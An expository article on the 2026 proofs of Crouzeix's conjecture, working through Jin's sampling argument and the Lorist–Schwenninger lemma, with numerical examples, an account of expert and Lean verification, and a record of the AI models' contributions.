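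The matrix B with rows (0.6, 1.6) and (0, −0.6), used in the earlier examples, illustrates the cancellation. Here f(z) = z, and the region is the interior of B's elliptical numerical range. The eigenvalues of B are 0.6 and −0.6, so the sample points are 0.3, −0.3 and 0. The matrix G has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). For u = (1, 0), the rule gives v ≈ (−1.42, 0.40). The only remaining unknown is ψ₁(0.3). Its coefficient is 1/0.91, about 1.10, from pairing the first sample with itself and −1.10 from pairing it with the origin, so the two terms cancel.

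### The inequality that is left

The known part G(I − wΛ)⁻¹ makes three contributions to the kernel sum:

| Samples paired | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Conjugate eigenvalues with each other | u*(4Q − 2P)u |
| Conjugate eigenvalues with the origin | 2 Re u*(G + Q)v |
| The origin with itself | 2v*Gv |

To get the first row, write x = λ̄ᵢλⱼ. The known part at wᵢ and the adjoint of the known part at wⱼ both have the entry Gᵢⱼ/(1 − x/2), and the kernel divides their sum by 1 − x/4. The identity

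1/((1 − x/2)(1 − x/4)) = 2/(1 − x/2) − 1/(1 − x/4)

turns the resulting matrix into 4Q − 2P.

Now put v = −G⁻¹Pu into the table, add the rows and write Y = Q − P. Most terms cancel. Since u was arbitrary, the result is a matrix inequality:

4Y − YG⁻¹P − PG⁻¹Y ⪰ 0.

A change of basis removes G. Multiply by (S⁻¹)* on the left and S⁻¹ on the right, and mark the matrices transformed in this way with a hat. Expanding the denominators in geometric series gives

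P̂ = I + T*T/4 + T*²T²/16 + … = Σ 4⁻ᵏ T*ᵏTᵏ,

Q̂ = I + T*T/2 + T*²T²/4 + … = Σ 2⁻ᵏ T*ᵏTᵏ.

Both series converge because T has a basis of eigenvectors with |λᵢ| ≤ 1, which keeps its powers bounded. Jin multiplies by G^(−1/2) on both sides instead, which puts T in a basis the preprint treats as balanced. The two versions differ only by a change of orthonormal basis, so they have the same norms and eigenvalues.

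With Ŷ = Q̂ − P̂, the inequality becomes

4Ŷ − ŶP̂ − P̂Ŷ ⪰ 0.

It no longer involves B, the region or the unknown functions. According to Wick's essay for Washington University in St. Louis, Townsend and Greenbaum described the decisive step as a sampling strategy that leads to a surprisingly simple positivity condition.

### From the inequality to the norm

Comparing the two series term by term gives a lower bound for Ŷ. For every k ≥ 1,

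2⁻ᵏ − 4⁻ᵏ ≥ 4⁻ᵏ,

with equality at k = 1. The terms for k = 0 cancel in Q̂ − P̂, so

Ŷ ⪰ P̂ − I.

Let e be a unit eigenvector of P̂ with eigenvalue α, and put y = e*Ŷe. The lower bound gives y ≥ α − 1. Testing the matrix inequality on e gives

(4 − 2α) y ≥ 0.

If α were larger than 2, the first factor would be negative and y would be greater than 1, which is impossible. So every eigenvalue α of P̂ is at most 2, which means P̂ ⪯ 2I.

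All the terms of P̂ are positive semidefinite. Dropping those with k ≥ 2 leaves

T*T/4 ⪯ P̂ − I ⪯ I,

and therefore ‖T‖ ≤ 2. This completes the proof for f(B), and the two limits from the previous section carry the bound over to f(A).

The bound on P̂ contains more information than the bound on the norm. It says that every unit vector x satisfies

‖Tx‖²/4 + ‖T²x‖²/16 + ‖T³x‖²/64 + … ≤ 1.

If T stretches x by a factor of nearly 2, higher powers of T must shrink it. For instance, if ‖Tx‖ = 1.99, then ‖T²x‖ is at most about 0.4. After taking the limits, the same inequality holds for T = f(A) as long as |f| ≤ 1 on W(A).

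### Why the scale is one half

The cancellation also works at other scales. Replace λ̄ᵢ/2 by sλ̄ᵢ for a number s between 0 and 1, and define P̂ with weights s²ᵏ and Q̂ with weights sᵏ. The same choice of v removes the unknown functions, and the remaining inequality is

(2/(1 − s))Ŷ − ŶP̂ − P̂Ŷ ⪰ 0.

The eigenvalue argument now gives α ≤ 1/(1 − s). Since s²T*T ⪯ P̂ − I, it follows that s²‖T‖² ≤ s/(1 − s), or

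‖T‖ ≤ 1/√(s(1 − s)).

The product s(1 − s) is largest at s = 1/2, where the bound is 2. The bound is 2.04 at s = 0.4 and 2.18 at s = 0.3. Every scale s between about 0.22 and 0.78 gives a smaller constant than 1 + √2.

The hard part was seeing that the correction could be cancelled at all. Whoever finds the cancellation does not also have to guess the right scale, because a first attempt at s = 0.3 would already have improved on the 2017 record, and one line of calculus would then have led to 1/2.

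### The test matrix

Let T now be the matrix with rows (0.6, 1.6) and (0, −0.6), let the region be the unit disk, and let f(z) = z. The numerical range of T touches the unit circle at 1 and −1, but the eigenvalues lie inside the circle, so the boundary weights exist. On the disk the correction is 0 because f(0) = 0, so H(w) = (I − wT)⁻¹. On the ellipse W(T) the correction is not 0, but the final inequality depends only on T, so the numbers below are the same for both regions.

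Because T² = 0.36·I, the even powers of T are multiples of I and the odd powers are multiples of T. The series sum to

P̂ = (I + T*T/4)/0.9919,  Q̂ = (I + T*T/2)/0.9676.

Both have the same eigenvectors as T*T, with these eigenvalues:

| Unit eigenvector | T*T | P̂ | Q̂ | Ŷ | (4 − 2α)y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3)/√10 | 3.24 | 1.825 | 2.708 | 0.883 | 0.309 |
| (3, −1)/√10 | 0.04 | 1.018 | 1.054 | 0.036 | 0.071 |

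Both eigenvalues of P̂ are below 2, and both numbers in the last column are positive. The inequality Ŷ ⪰ P̂ − I also holds, since 0.883 > 0.825 and 0.036 > 0.018. For the vector that T stretches most, ‖T‖²/4 = 0.81, while P̂ − I has the eigenvalue 0.825. The difference of about 0.015 comes from the higher powers, which the last step of the proof drops. This difference is small here, and most of the gap between ‖T‖ = 1.8 and the bound 2 arises because the larger eigenvalue of P̂ is 1.825 rather than 2.

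### Equality for 2J

The proof has no slack at any step for 2J, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), which has norm 2. Its numerical range is the closed unit disk and its square is 0, so both series stop after the term with k = 1. P̂ is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, Q̂ with entries 1 and 3, and Ŷ with entries 0 and 1. In the direction (0, 1), α = 2 and y = 1, so (4 − 2α)y = 0. The estimate Ŷ ⪰ P̂ − I is an equality, and the higher terms that the proof drops are 0.

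The theorem does not apply directly to 2J, which has no basis of eigenvectors. But 2J is the limit, as ε → 0, of Jin's matrices with rows (ε, 2√(1 − ε²)) and (0, −ε), which do have such a basis. At ε = 0.1 the larger eigenvalue of P̂ is already 1.995.

A multiple cJ with c > 2 shows how the inequality fails. It gives α = 1 + c²/4 and y = c²/4, so

(4 − 2α)y = (2 − c²/2)·c²/4,

which is negative as soon as c exceeds 2. The inequality also rules out the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, −1), which has norm 1 + √2 in Ransford and Schwenninger's 2017 example. For this matrix P̂ has an eigenvalue of about 2.62, so no function H can satisfy the conditions of the completion theorem.

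The inequality for the powers of T also restricts when equality can hold. If ‖f(A)x‖ = 2 for some unit vector x, then the k = 1 term already reaches the bound on the whole sum, so f(A)²x = 0. But if a matrix T has a basis of eigenvectors, T²x = 0 implies Tx = 0. Every f(B) in the proof has such a basis, so its norm is strictly below 2, and equality can appear only in the limit.

Jin's follow-up preprint of 1 September, *Rigidity at the Extremal Crouzeix Constant* (2026), proves that the largest ratio for a matrix A is exactly 2 only if W(A) is a disk of positive radius. The test matrix's numerical range is a non-circular ellipse, so its largest ratio over all polynomials is below 2. To analyse equality, Jin used the lemma from Lorist and Schwenninger's proof instead of the sampling step, probably because the lemma does not require a basis of eigenvectors and so applies at equality.

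### The general theorem

The general form of the completion theorem states that, for a number m ≥ 2, ‖T‖ ≤ m if H(w) − (2/m)(I − wT)⁻¹ is a polynomial in B* and the other conditions hold unchanged. Jin takes the samples at λ̄ᵢ/m and the origin. For m > 2, the correction at the origin is (1 − 2/m)I instead of 0. This adds a term to the final inequality, but the eigenvalue argument still gives P̂ ⪯ 2I, where P̂ is now Σ m⁻²ᵏ T*ᵏTᵏ. Jin needs this general form for problems other than the numerical range.

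### Who supplied what

In the Data Availability Statement at the end of *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, Jin credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with two connected ideas: sampling the kernel at scaled conjugate eigenvalues, with scale 1/2 for the numerical range, and adding the sample at the origin that cancels the correction. Jin identifies the equations in the proof where these ideas appear and takes full responsibility for the correctness of all the mathematics.

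Other parts of the proof are older. Jin describes the boundary weights and the companion transform as classical, citing the Delyons and Crouzeix among others, and the positivity of the Herglotz kernel as a standard fact. Evaluating a positive kernel at finitely many points is also a familiar technique, used to obtain the Pick matrices of interpolation theory. Interpolation problems normally fix the points in advance, but in Jin's proof the points depend on the unknown matrix T, and the vector at the origin depends on all the other vectors.

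The disclosure does not assign credit for the function H(w), for the observation that its correction is a polynomial in B*, or for the eigenvalue argument at the end. These could be Jin's own work, or they could have come from the run, since Townsend says that it ended with a proof, which would have needed some version of all three. The published record of the conversation is the best place to check, because it is better evidence than a short statement at the end of a preprint.

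Still, the statement supports Weisstein's description of the key argument as the model's. Before the sampling step, Jin's proof has a positive matrix function containing n unknown functions, but no bound on ‖T‖. The algebra after that step fits on a page and uses only eigenvalues and geometric series. *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem* (2026), a later preprint with two further proofs, summarizes Jin's method by what comes before and after the sampling, namely the completion relative to an auxiliary basis and the "ordered weighted Gramians", which are the sums P̂ and Q̂.

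### Changes between versions

The sampling step seems to have been in the proof since the first version, which Jin posted ten days before submitting the fourth. China Newsweek described the first version as changing the values and combining the results in a new way, which fits the choice of points and vectors in version 4.

The best-documented change is the auxiliary basis that Elijah Winners suggested. Without it, one has to adjust f so that its values at the eigenvalues of B are all different. One way is to replace f(z) with f(z) + δz for a small δ. The new values at βᵢ and βⱼ coincide only if

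δ = −(f(βᵢ) − f(βⱼ))/(βᵢ − βⱼ),

so at most n(n − 1)/2 values of δ are bad. One then rescales the function to keep it bounded by 1, proves the norm bound, and lets δ go to 0.

That adds a third limit to the proof. With the auxiliary basis, a repeated eigenvalue of T only makes some of the sample points coincide. Their vectors still point along different coordinates, so the cancellation is unchanged.

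## How the proof was checked

Jin posted the first version of the proof on 27 July 2026 on Preprints.org, which does not referee papers, so readers had to check it. By 13 August, the specialists Alex Townsend, Anne Greenbaum and Michel Crouzeix had confirmed the proof.

### The expert readings

ChatGPT led the first of them, Townsend, to the preprint on 30 July, so Jin did not have to seek him out. ChatGPT found no errors in the proof, but this was weak evidence because it had earlier produced faulty proofs itself. Townsend skimmed the paper, saw nothing obviously wrong and began a careful check, according to China Newsweek's account on 网易.

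The first version explained the sampling step only briefly. Townsend first wondered why, if the step was right, nobody had proved the conjecture in all those years. Townsend then spent a few hours working through it with pen and paper, and also ran some numerical tests. The step held up, and Townsend called it "somewhat magical".

The sampling step is easy to test on a computer because the unknown correction must leave the sum that Jin gets from the Herglotz kernel exactly unchanged. Take the matrix T with rows (0.6, 1.6) and (0, −0.6), with f(z) = z and u = (1, 0). When the region is the unit disk, the correction is 0. Pairing the sample at 0.3 with itself then contributes 2.680, pairing it with the sample at the origin contributes −5.118, and pairing the origin sample with itself contributes 2.532, for a total of 0.094. When the region is the ellipse W(T), the correction is nonzero and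 changes the first contribution to 2.762 and the second to −5.200, but the total is still 0.094. If Jin had chosen the wrong vector at the origin, the two totals would differ.

Once about 90 percent sure of the proof, Townsend asked Greenbaum and several other colleagues to check it separately. They used different approaches, and all accepted the argument. If each reader misses a serious error one time in five, two further independent readings that find no error would cut a 10 percent doubt to less than half a percent. Readers are not fully independent, because they might all trust the same classical lemma, but the lemmas here had been in use for years.

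Crouzeix also went through the proof from the beginning. According to Weisstein, Townsend and Greenbaum report in their SIAM News article that they and Crouzeix checked it independently. The article is dated 15 August, but on 13 August the 新智元 report on 网易 had already named Crouzeix among the people who had verified the proof. On 20 August Crouzeix, an emeritus professor at the University of Rennes, wrote to China Newsweek, "my conjecture has become a theorem."

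Townsend and Greenbaum also exchanged e-mails with Jin. The parts reported in the press concern Jin's education, the ultrasound research and the sixteen-hour run, not disputed points in the proof.

### From the first version to the fourth

Jin had posted four versions of *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* by 7 August. China Newsweek's account mentions no gap or correction in any of them. The fourth version thanks one person, Elijah Winners, for the auxiliary basis, which simplified the proof but was not needed to repair it.

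Townsend began reading a week before the fourth version appeared, so the expert readings started from an earlier text. This matters little for the conjecture, since the sampling step was there from the start. It matters more for the fourth version's further theorems about annuli, ellipses and other regions, because Townsend, Greenbaum and Crouzeix vouched for the proof of the conjecture, not for everything else in the paper.

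### The formal proof

Jin's GitHub repository also contains a proof in Lean 4 and an axiom audit, according to IT之家. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows logically from the previous ones. Wick confirms in an essay for Washington University in St. Louis that the repository includes a formal verification. Neither source gives the code's length, its author or the exact theorem it proves, and the preprint of 7 August does not mention the Lean proof. The code's validity does not depend on whether Jin or a model wrote it, because the kernel applies the same rules to both.

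It matters which theorem the Lean code proves. Crouzeix's conjecture is about polynomials and finite matrices, so a Lean proof of that statement would cover the whole conjecture. The extensions to holomorphic functions and to operators on infinite-dimensional spaces then need only standard approximation arguments. If the code proved only the completion theorem, which is about matrices alone, a reader would still have to check the double-layer calculus by hand.

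An axiom audit detects shortcuts in a proof by listing every axiom behind the final theorem. For an ordinary proof, the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a review of other Lean proofs by the company noze, explains that the keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a lemma without a proof. Lean then also accepts everything built on that lemma. Another shortcut is the command "native_decide", which relies on the compiler for part of the verification and so increases the amount of software one has to trust. An author could also declare an unproved lemma as a new axiom.

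Even after a clean audit, a person has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is Crouzeix's conjecture, because the kernel cannot check this. A mistake in the translation produces what noze calls "a theorem that is true and off target".

With Crouzeix's conjecture, such a mistake could easily occur in the choice of norm, because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, offers several for matrices. If the author picked the largest absolute value of an entry, the theorem would be true but too weak, because this number never exceeds the operator norm and is often smaller. For T it is 1.6, while the operator norm is 1.8. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared absolute values of the entries, would do less harm. It would make the statement false, so nobody could complete the proof and the mistake would come to light. For example, if p is the constant polynomial 1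 and A is any 5-by-5 matrix, p(A) is the identity matrix, whose Frobenius norm is √5, about 2.24, which exceeds the conjecture's bound of 2.

The definition of the numerical range must also use the Euclidean length. Mathlib's default norm for an ordinary list of complex numbers is the largest absolute value among its entries. With that norm, (1, 1) would count as a unit vector, and the numerical range of the matrix J with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) would grow from a disk of radius 1/2 to a disk of radius 1. The ratio in this example, which shows that 2 is the best constant, would then fall from 2 to 1.

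One natural way to write the conjecture is that if |p(z)| ≤ M for every z in W(A), then ‖p(A)‖ ≤ 2M. This is false for the 0-by-0 matrix, which Lean allows. There are no unit vectors in dimension 0, so the numerical range is empty and the condition holds even for M = −1, but ‖p(A)‖ is 0, which is greater than −2. The formal statement has to exclude this case or require M to be nonnegative.

Careful people make such mistakes too. Google DeepMind invites corrections to incorrect formalisations in its library of formally stated conjectures, according to Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*. The statement of Crouzeix's conjecture is at least short to read, because it needs only matrices, polynomials, a norm and the numerical range.

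### Why specialists could check it quickly

After pen-and-paper work and a few numerical tests, Townsend was confident enough to involve other people, without needing the Lean code. It helped that the proof is short. Its central theorem takes about two pages, and the rest consists mostly of classical constructions. OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture had the same advantage. Princeton mathematician Noga Alon told Scientific American that it was surprisingly short for such a well-known conjecture.

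The readers also knew the tools already. Crouzeix had used the double-layer calculus for two decades, and Greenbaum had extended the 2017 argument. Ryan O'Loughlin of the University of Reading, who has worked on the conjecture since 2021, told China Newsweek that Jin's proof was like adjusting the knobs on an existing machine. A specialist could therefore go straight to the new part of the argument. Jin had identified it in the first version by disclosing which step came from ChatGPT.

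The proof has two parts. The completion theorem derives the bound 2 from a matrix function H(w) with certain properties, and the double-layer calculus supplies H(w). A reader can check either part without understanding the other, and the details of one would not hide an error in the other.

The known examples also test the proof. J has a ratio of exactly 2, so an algebra mistake that gave a smaller constant would contradict a two-line calculation. Jin's method passes this test at every sampling scale s, because the bound 1/√(s(1 − s)) is never below 2. The test rules out many simple mistakes, but it could not have caught an error that left the constant at 2.

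The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much harder for people to read. It first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Computers could certify it, but Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone would ever understand it. People understood Jin's argument as they checked it.

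A correct proof may still take separate work to understand. *A digestion of the proof of Sendov's conjecture* (Tao, 2026) explains another recent proof that involved AI. Sendov's conjecture states that if all the zeros of a polynomial of degree at least 2 lie in the unit disk, then each zero is within distance 1 of a zero of the derivative. For Crouzeix's conjecture, part of this explanatory work came from later papers that proved the theorem again.

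### Later proofs of the theorem

Luo Qinyu, a scientist at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, posted a third preprint proving the conjecture on 25 August. It gives two routes to the constant 2 and comes with proof material that a computer can check, according to China Newsweek. Luo also used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the preprint's second version, Luo wrote that the model helped propose, refine and check both routes, while Luo chose the research direction and the final arguments and checked the mathematics.

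O'Loughlin read Luo's paper and considered it essentially a reworking of Jin's proof, with little new in it. It is still useful as a check, because reworking a proof means going through its steps again, and a gap that a reader might miss can become obvious when one tries to write the step differently. The computer-checkable material adds a second formal check to the one in Jin's repository.

Luo probably wrote *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem*. The paper cites Jin's theorem and that of Lorist and Schwenninger but does not use either as a starting point. Because it derives the constant 2 again instead of assuming it, an error in the original proof would not carry over unless the paper repeated it or made a new one.

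*On the abstract approach to spectral constants*, from September, supports the result in a different way. It proves a more general conjecture by Clouâtre, Ostermann and Ransford, in which a function algebra replaces the polynomials and the region need not be a numerical range. They had already shown that their conjecture implies Crouzeix's. The paper credits Jin with an important special case, in which a single basis diagonalises all the matrices involved, but its proof of the general case uses the perturbation lemma from Lorist and Schwenninger's proof instead of Jin's sampling. It therefore confirms that the constant 2 is correct even if the sampling step contains an error, but it doesn't check that step. The best evidence for the sampling step remains the line-by-line readings by Townsend, Greenbaum and Crouzeix.

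By autumn, specialists were citing the theorem as settled. In a paper dated 31 October, Looi lists Jin's Theorem 1 beside Lorist and Schwenninger's result as a proof of the conjecture for ordinary functions, then considers the harder question of functions whose values are matrices.

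## The second proof, by Lorist and Schwenninger

Emiel Lorist of Delft University of Technology and Felix Schwenninger of the University of Twente posted a second proof of Crouzeix's conjecture while specialists were still checking the first. Weisstein dates their preprint to 4 August 2026. In his Washington University in St. Louis essay, Wick describes the proof as "different and much shorter". It applies all the powers of f(A) to one vector, the one that f(A) stretches most. It doesn't need a basis of eigenvectors, so A doesn't have to be modified.

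### A lemma without a numerical range

The new ingredient is a lemma about operators alone, which *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* restates and uses. It involves three operators:

- T acts on a Hilbert space H, which for an n-by-n matrix is just the space of vectors with n complex entries.
- V is an isometry from H into another, usually larger, Hilbert space K. An isometry preserves lengths, so ‖Vx‖ = ‖x‖ for every x.
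- Q acts on K and has norm at most 1. (It has nothing to do with the matrix Q in Jin's proof.)

For n = 1, 2, 3, … let

Eₙ = 2V*Q*ⁿV − T*ⁿ.

The lemma states that if the norms ‖Eₙ‖ all stay below some number M, and every Eₙ commutes with T, then ‖T‖ ≤ 2.

When every Eₙ is 0, Tⁿ = 2V*QⁿV for every n, and operator theorists say that T has a 2-dilation. The conclusion is then immediate, because T = 2V*QV and neither V nor Q lengthens a vector. The lemma allows an error Eₙ in the equation for each Tⁿ.

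Both assumptions about the errors are necessary, as two examples show. In both, take Q = 0, so that Eₙ = −T*ⁿ. If T is 5J, where J has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), the errors are bounded but E₁ does not commute with T. If T is the number 5, the errors commute with T but grow like 5ⁿ. In both cases ‖T‖ = 5.

The size of M does not matter in this proof, as long as the bound holds for all n. The earlier constants, 11.08 and 1 + √2, depended on how large the companion term or its function g could be.

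### Where V and Q come from

The proof uses the curve around W(A), the function f with |f| ≤ 1, and the positive semidefinite weights P(σ) from the double-layer calculus. Let T = f(A).

The space K consists of functions h that attach a vector h(σ) to each point σ of the curve. The squared length of h is the integral of ‖h(σ)‖² along the curve. V spreads a vector x over the curve according to the weights:

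(Vx)(σ) = (P(σ)/2)^(1/2) x,

where the power 1/2 means the positive semidefinite square root. The squared length of Vx is the integral of x*P(σ)x/2, which equals ‖x‖² because the weights have total mass 2I. So V is an isometry.

Q multiplies the vector at σ by the number f(σ), which cannot lengthen it because |f(σ)| ≤ 1. The adjoint V* gathers the vectors on the curve back into a single vector, using the same square roots. Doing all three in turn gives

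V*QⁿV = ½ ∫ f(σ)ⁿ P(σ) ds = Φ(fⁿ),

the double-layer average of fⁿ. On the larger space K, multiplying by f² is the same as applying Q twice, so a single pair V, Q describes the averages of all the powers.

To identify the errors, write gₙ for the partner of fⁿ. The double-layer identity is 2Φ(fⁿ) = Tⁿ + gₙ(A)*, and taking adjoints gives

Eₙ = gₙ(A).

Eₙ and T commute because both are functions of A. Since |fⁿ| ≤ 1, Cauchy's formula bounds ‖Tⁿ‖ by 1/(2π) times the integral of ‖(σI − A)⁻¹‖ along the curve. Since ‖Φ(fⁿ)‖ ≤ 1, ‖Eₙ‖ is at most 2 plus that bound. Neither bound depends on n, so the lemma applies and gives ‖f(A)‖ ≤ 2. Shrinking the curve onto W(A) proves the theorem.

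### An upper bound for m₁

To prove the lemma for a finite-dimensional H, let κ = ‖T‖ and suppose that κ > 2. Choose a unit vector x with ‖Tx‖ = κ. Then T*Tx = κ²x. With ⟨y, x⟩ for the inner product x*y, let

m₁ = Re⟨E₁Tx, x⟩.

For T = f(A), this is the real part of x*g(A)f(A)x, the same number m that kept the 2017 argument from giving the constant 2. The proof bounds m from above and below and shows that the bounds contradict each other.

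Both bounds involve the vector

u = VTx − κQVx.

It compares applying T and then V to x with applying V and then Q, rescaled by κ. For T = 2J on the unit disk, where κ = 2, the two agree and u = 0.

Because ‖VTx‖ = κ and ‖QVx‖ ≤ 1, expanding the squared length of u gives

‖u‖² ≤ 2κ² − 2κ Re⟨VTx, QVx⟩.

The definition of E₁ gives 2 Re⟨VTx, QVx⟩ = m₁ + κ². Substituting this and rearranging yields the upper bound

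κm₁ ≤ κ²(2 − κ) − ‖u‖².

So if κ is above 2, m₁ has to be negative.

### A lower bound from all the powers

The lower bound uses the corresponding number for every power,

mₙ = Re⟨EₙTⁿx, x⟩.

The aim is to relate each mₙ to the next. By the definition of Eₙ₊₁,

mₙ₊₁ = 2 Re⟨VTⁿ⁺¹x, Qⁿ⁺¹Vx⟩ − ‖Tⁿ⁺¹x‖².

Now replace one factor QVx by (VTx − u)/κ, which is the definition of u rearranged. This produces the inner product of VTⁿ⁺¹x with QⁿVTx, and by the definition of Eₙ,

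2⟨VTⁿ⁺¹x, QⁿVTx⟩ = ⟨EₙTⁿ⁺¹x, Tx⟩ + ‖Tⁿ⁺¹x‖².

At this point the commutation assumption comes in. Since EₙT = TEₙ and T*Tx = κ²x,

⟨EₙTⁿ⁺¹x, Tx⟩ = ⟨TEₙTⁿx, Tx⟩ = κ²⟨EₙTⁿx, x⟩.

Putting the pieces together gives an exact relation:

κmₙ = mₙ₊₁ + (1 − 1/κ)‖Tⁿ⁺¹x‖² + (2/κ) Re⟨VTⁿ⁺¹x, Qⁿu⟩.

The last term could be negative, but its absolute value is at most (2/κ)‖Tⁿ⁺¹x‖ ‖u‖. With t = ‖Tⁿ⁺¹x‖, the last two terms together are therefore at least

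(1 − 1/κ)t² − (2/κ)t‖u‖,

and this quadratic in t is never below −‖u‖²/(κ(κ − 1)). Nobody needs to know how long Tⁿ⁺¹x actually is. The result is

κmₙ ≥ mₙ₊₁ − ‖u‖²/(κ(κ − 1)).

Start with n = 1, divide by κ, and use the same inequality to replace m₂, then m₃, and so on. After N steps,

m₁ ≥ m_{N+1}/κ^N − ‖u‖²/(κ(κ − 1)) · (1/κ + 1/κ² + … + 1/κ^N).

The numbers mₙ are bounded, because ‖Eₙ‖ ≤ M and ‖Tⁿ‖ ≤ 2 + M. The first term on the right therefore tends to 0 as N grows. The geometric series adds up to 1/(κ − 1), so

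κm₁ ≥ −‖u‖²/(κ − 1)².

If m₁ were any lower, m₂, m₃ and the later terms would have to fall exponentially, which is impossible for a bounded sequence.

Combining the two bounds gives

‖u‖²(1 − 1/(κ − 1)²) ≤ κ²(2 − κ).

Suppose, for instance, that κ = 2.2. The factor on the left is 1 − 1/1.44, or about 0.306, and the right side is 4.84 · (−0.2), or −0.968. The inequality would read 0.306‖u‖² ≤ −0.968, but the left side cannot be negative. The same contradiction occurs for every κ above 2, since κ − 1 is then above 1, and therefore ‖T‖ ≤ 2.

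In an infinite-dimensional space, there may be no unit vector that T stretches by the full factor κ. One then takes a sequence of unit vectors whose stretch factors approach κ. Along this sequence, the equation T*Tx = κ²x holds up to an error that tends to 0, and the argument still holds in the limit for any fixed number of steps N.

### Why one power is not enough

The lower bound is needed because m₁ can be negative. For example, if the region is the interior of the ellipse with half-axes 1 and 0.8, and f(z) = z, then the partner function is g(z) = z/9 and m₁ is the real part of x*A²x/9. For the matrix A with rows (0.6, 1.6) and (0, −0.6), A² = 0.36·I and m₁ = 0.04. Multiplying this matrix by 0.8i turns its numerical range into an upright ellipse with half-axes 0.64 and 0.8, which still fits inside the original one. The square of the new matrix is −0.2304·I, so m₁ is about −0.026.

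In this example, the region is larger than the numerical range, and f is not the function that gives the largest norm. Removing both features rules out a negative m₁ for 2-by-2 matrices but not for 3-by-3 ones. m₁ can be negative because g takes averages of the conjugate of f over the curve, and at some points these averages differ so much from the conjugate of f that fg has a negative real part.

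Using only n = 1, the best available lower bound is m₁ ≥ −1, which the 2017 argument obtains by choosing f to maximise the norm. Combined with m₁ ≤ κ(2 − κ), this gives κ ≤ 1 + √2. The example of Ransford and Schwenninger shows that E₁ alone cannot give a better bound. Their matrix T = f(M) has rows (1, 2) and (0, −1) and norm 1 + √2. It satisfies T² = I and commutes with E₁ = −T, and m₁ is exactly −1.

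The higher powers exclude the example. From E₁ = −T it follows that V*Q*V is the matrix R with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), a quarter turn. R preserves lengths and Q* cannot increase them, so Q*V has to equal VR. That determines all the later errors, since V*Q*ⁿV = Rⁿ:

E₂ = 2R² − I = −3I,  E₃ = 2R³ − T*³ = T − 2T*.

E₂ commutes with T, but E₃ does not, because T does not commute with its adjoint. The example therefore passes the lemma's test at the first two powers but not at the third. Even before that failure, the numbers mₙ fall from −1 to −3 to about −10.7, a pattern that boundedness rules out.

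### From a hotel room in San José to July 2026

In an interview with the University of Twente's newspaper U-Today, Schwenninger traced the work back about ten years. The Dutch version, ter Denge's *UT’er kraakt twintig jaar oud wiskundeprobleem* (2026), appeared on 25 August. Schwenninger recalled being a postdoctoral researcher at a conference in San José, playing with formulas in a hotel room instead of preparing a presentation, and finding a trick that gave the constant 2.4 much more simply. This fits the 2017 workshop and the four-factor argument in the note with Ransford.

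Schwenninger told ter Denge that testing and refining the trick then took nine years, though the work was not continuous. The interview credits several people, including Crouzeix and the doctoral student Jens de Vries, with earlier contributions.

In their AI disclosure, Lorist and Schwenninger date their sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to 25 and 26 July and say that they learned of Jin's preprint on 28 July. Jin posted it on 27 July, so the model could not have found it online during those sessions. During the remaining week before they posted their own proof, however, they knew that someone had reached the constant 2.

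Lorist and Schwenninger asked the model to improve the proof of 1 + √2, a much narrower task than Jin's. Lorist showed Schwenninger the results, which fitted their earlier insights very well. When ter Denge asked whether ChatGPT had solved the problem, Schwenninger said no and described its part as "pointing towards a path that fitted our initial guesses".

That answer is fair if solving the problem includes the years of work that led to it. But Schwenninger also spoke of putting in the final piece "with the idea of ChatGPT", so the model contributed a mathematical idea. Lorist and Schwenninger chose which proof to improve and recognised that the model's suggestion matched what they knew. Jin's disclosure is more specific in that it links the model's ideas to numbered equations.

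The preprint came out during IWOTA, a workshop on operator theory held at Université Laval in Quebec from 3 to 7 August, according to CRM-CNRS's *Participation at IWOTA 2026*. Schwenninger was there to give a keynote about all the attempts to solve the conjecture, and he rewrote the talk that week to present the solution. The Canadian Mathematical Society's *International Workshop on Operator Theory and its Applications (IWOTA 2026)* lists Ransford, who works at Laval, among the other speakers.

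### How the two proofs compare

Both proofs begin with the double-layer averages of all the powers of f. Jin collects them in H(w), a function with nonnegative real part, while Lorist and Schwenninger write them as V*QⁿV. The two forms are equivalent by a classical theorem of Herglotz and Naimark. Any such H comes from an isometry V and a unitary operator Q on a larger space, and the coefficients of H determine the products V*QⁿV. *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* combines the two methods. It builds a function like Jin's H, uses the theorem to obtain V and Q, and finishes with the Lorist–Schwenninger lemma.

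The proofs then differ in how they handle the unknown companion terms. Jin's sampling step cancels them, which requires a basis in which they are all diagonal. To get one, Jin approximates A by the nearby matrix B, which requires an extra limit. Lorist and Schwenninger keep the terms and use only the fact that they commute with f(A), which lets them compare each power's contribution with the next. They do not need to approximate A, and the lemma applies directly to operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, whereas Jin first proves the theorem for matrices and then extends it.

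Jin's argument gives more information about the higher powers of T, because it bounds a weighted sum over all of them, while the lemma bounds only ‖T‖. When ‖T‖ is exactly 2, every inequality in the proof of the lemma must be an equality, so T²x, T³x and all later vectors have the same length as u. Jin's inequality also gives T²x = 0 in this case, so u = 0, as in the example 2J.

In *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, Jin also treats boundary weights with a total mass other than 2, and this may look like an advantage of the sampling method. But the second proof extends in the same way. If ρ replaces the 2 in the definition of Eₙ, the same steps lead to

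‖u‖²(1 − ρ/(2(κ − 1)²)) ≤ 2κ²(1 − κ/ρ).

When ρ ≥ 2, the left side is nonnegative. The right side would be negative if κ were greater than ρ, so ‖T‖ ≤ ρ. Jin's general theorem also assumes ρ ≥ 2.

The lemma is easier to reuse than Jin's proof, since one only has to find V and Q and check that the errors are bounded and commute with T. It is also easier to follow on a first reading, because its main step is minimizing a quadratic, while Jin's choice of sample points looks arbitrary until the unknown terms disappear.

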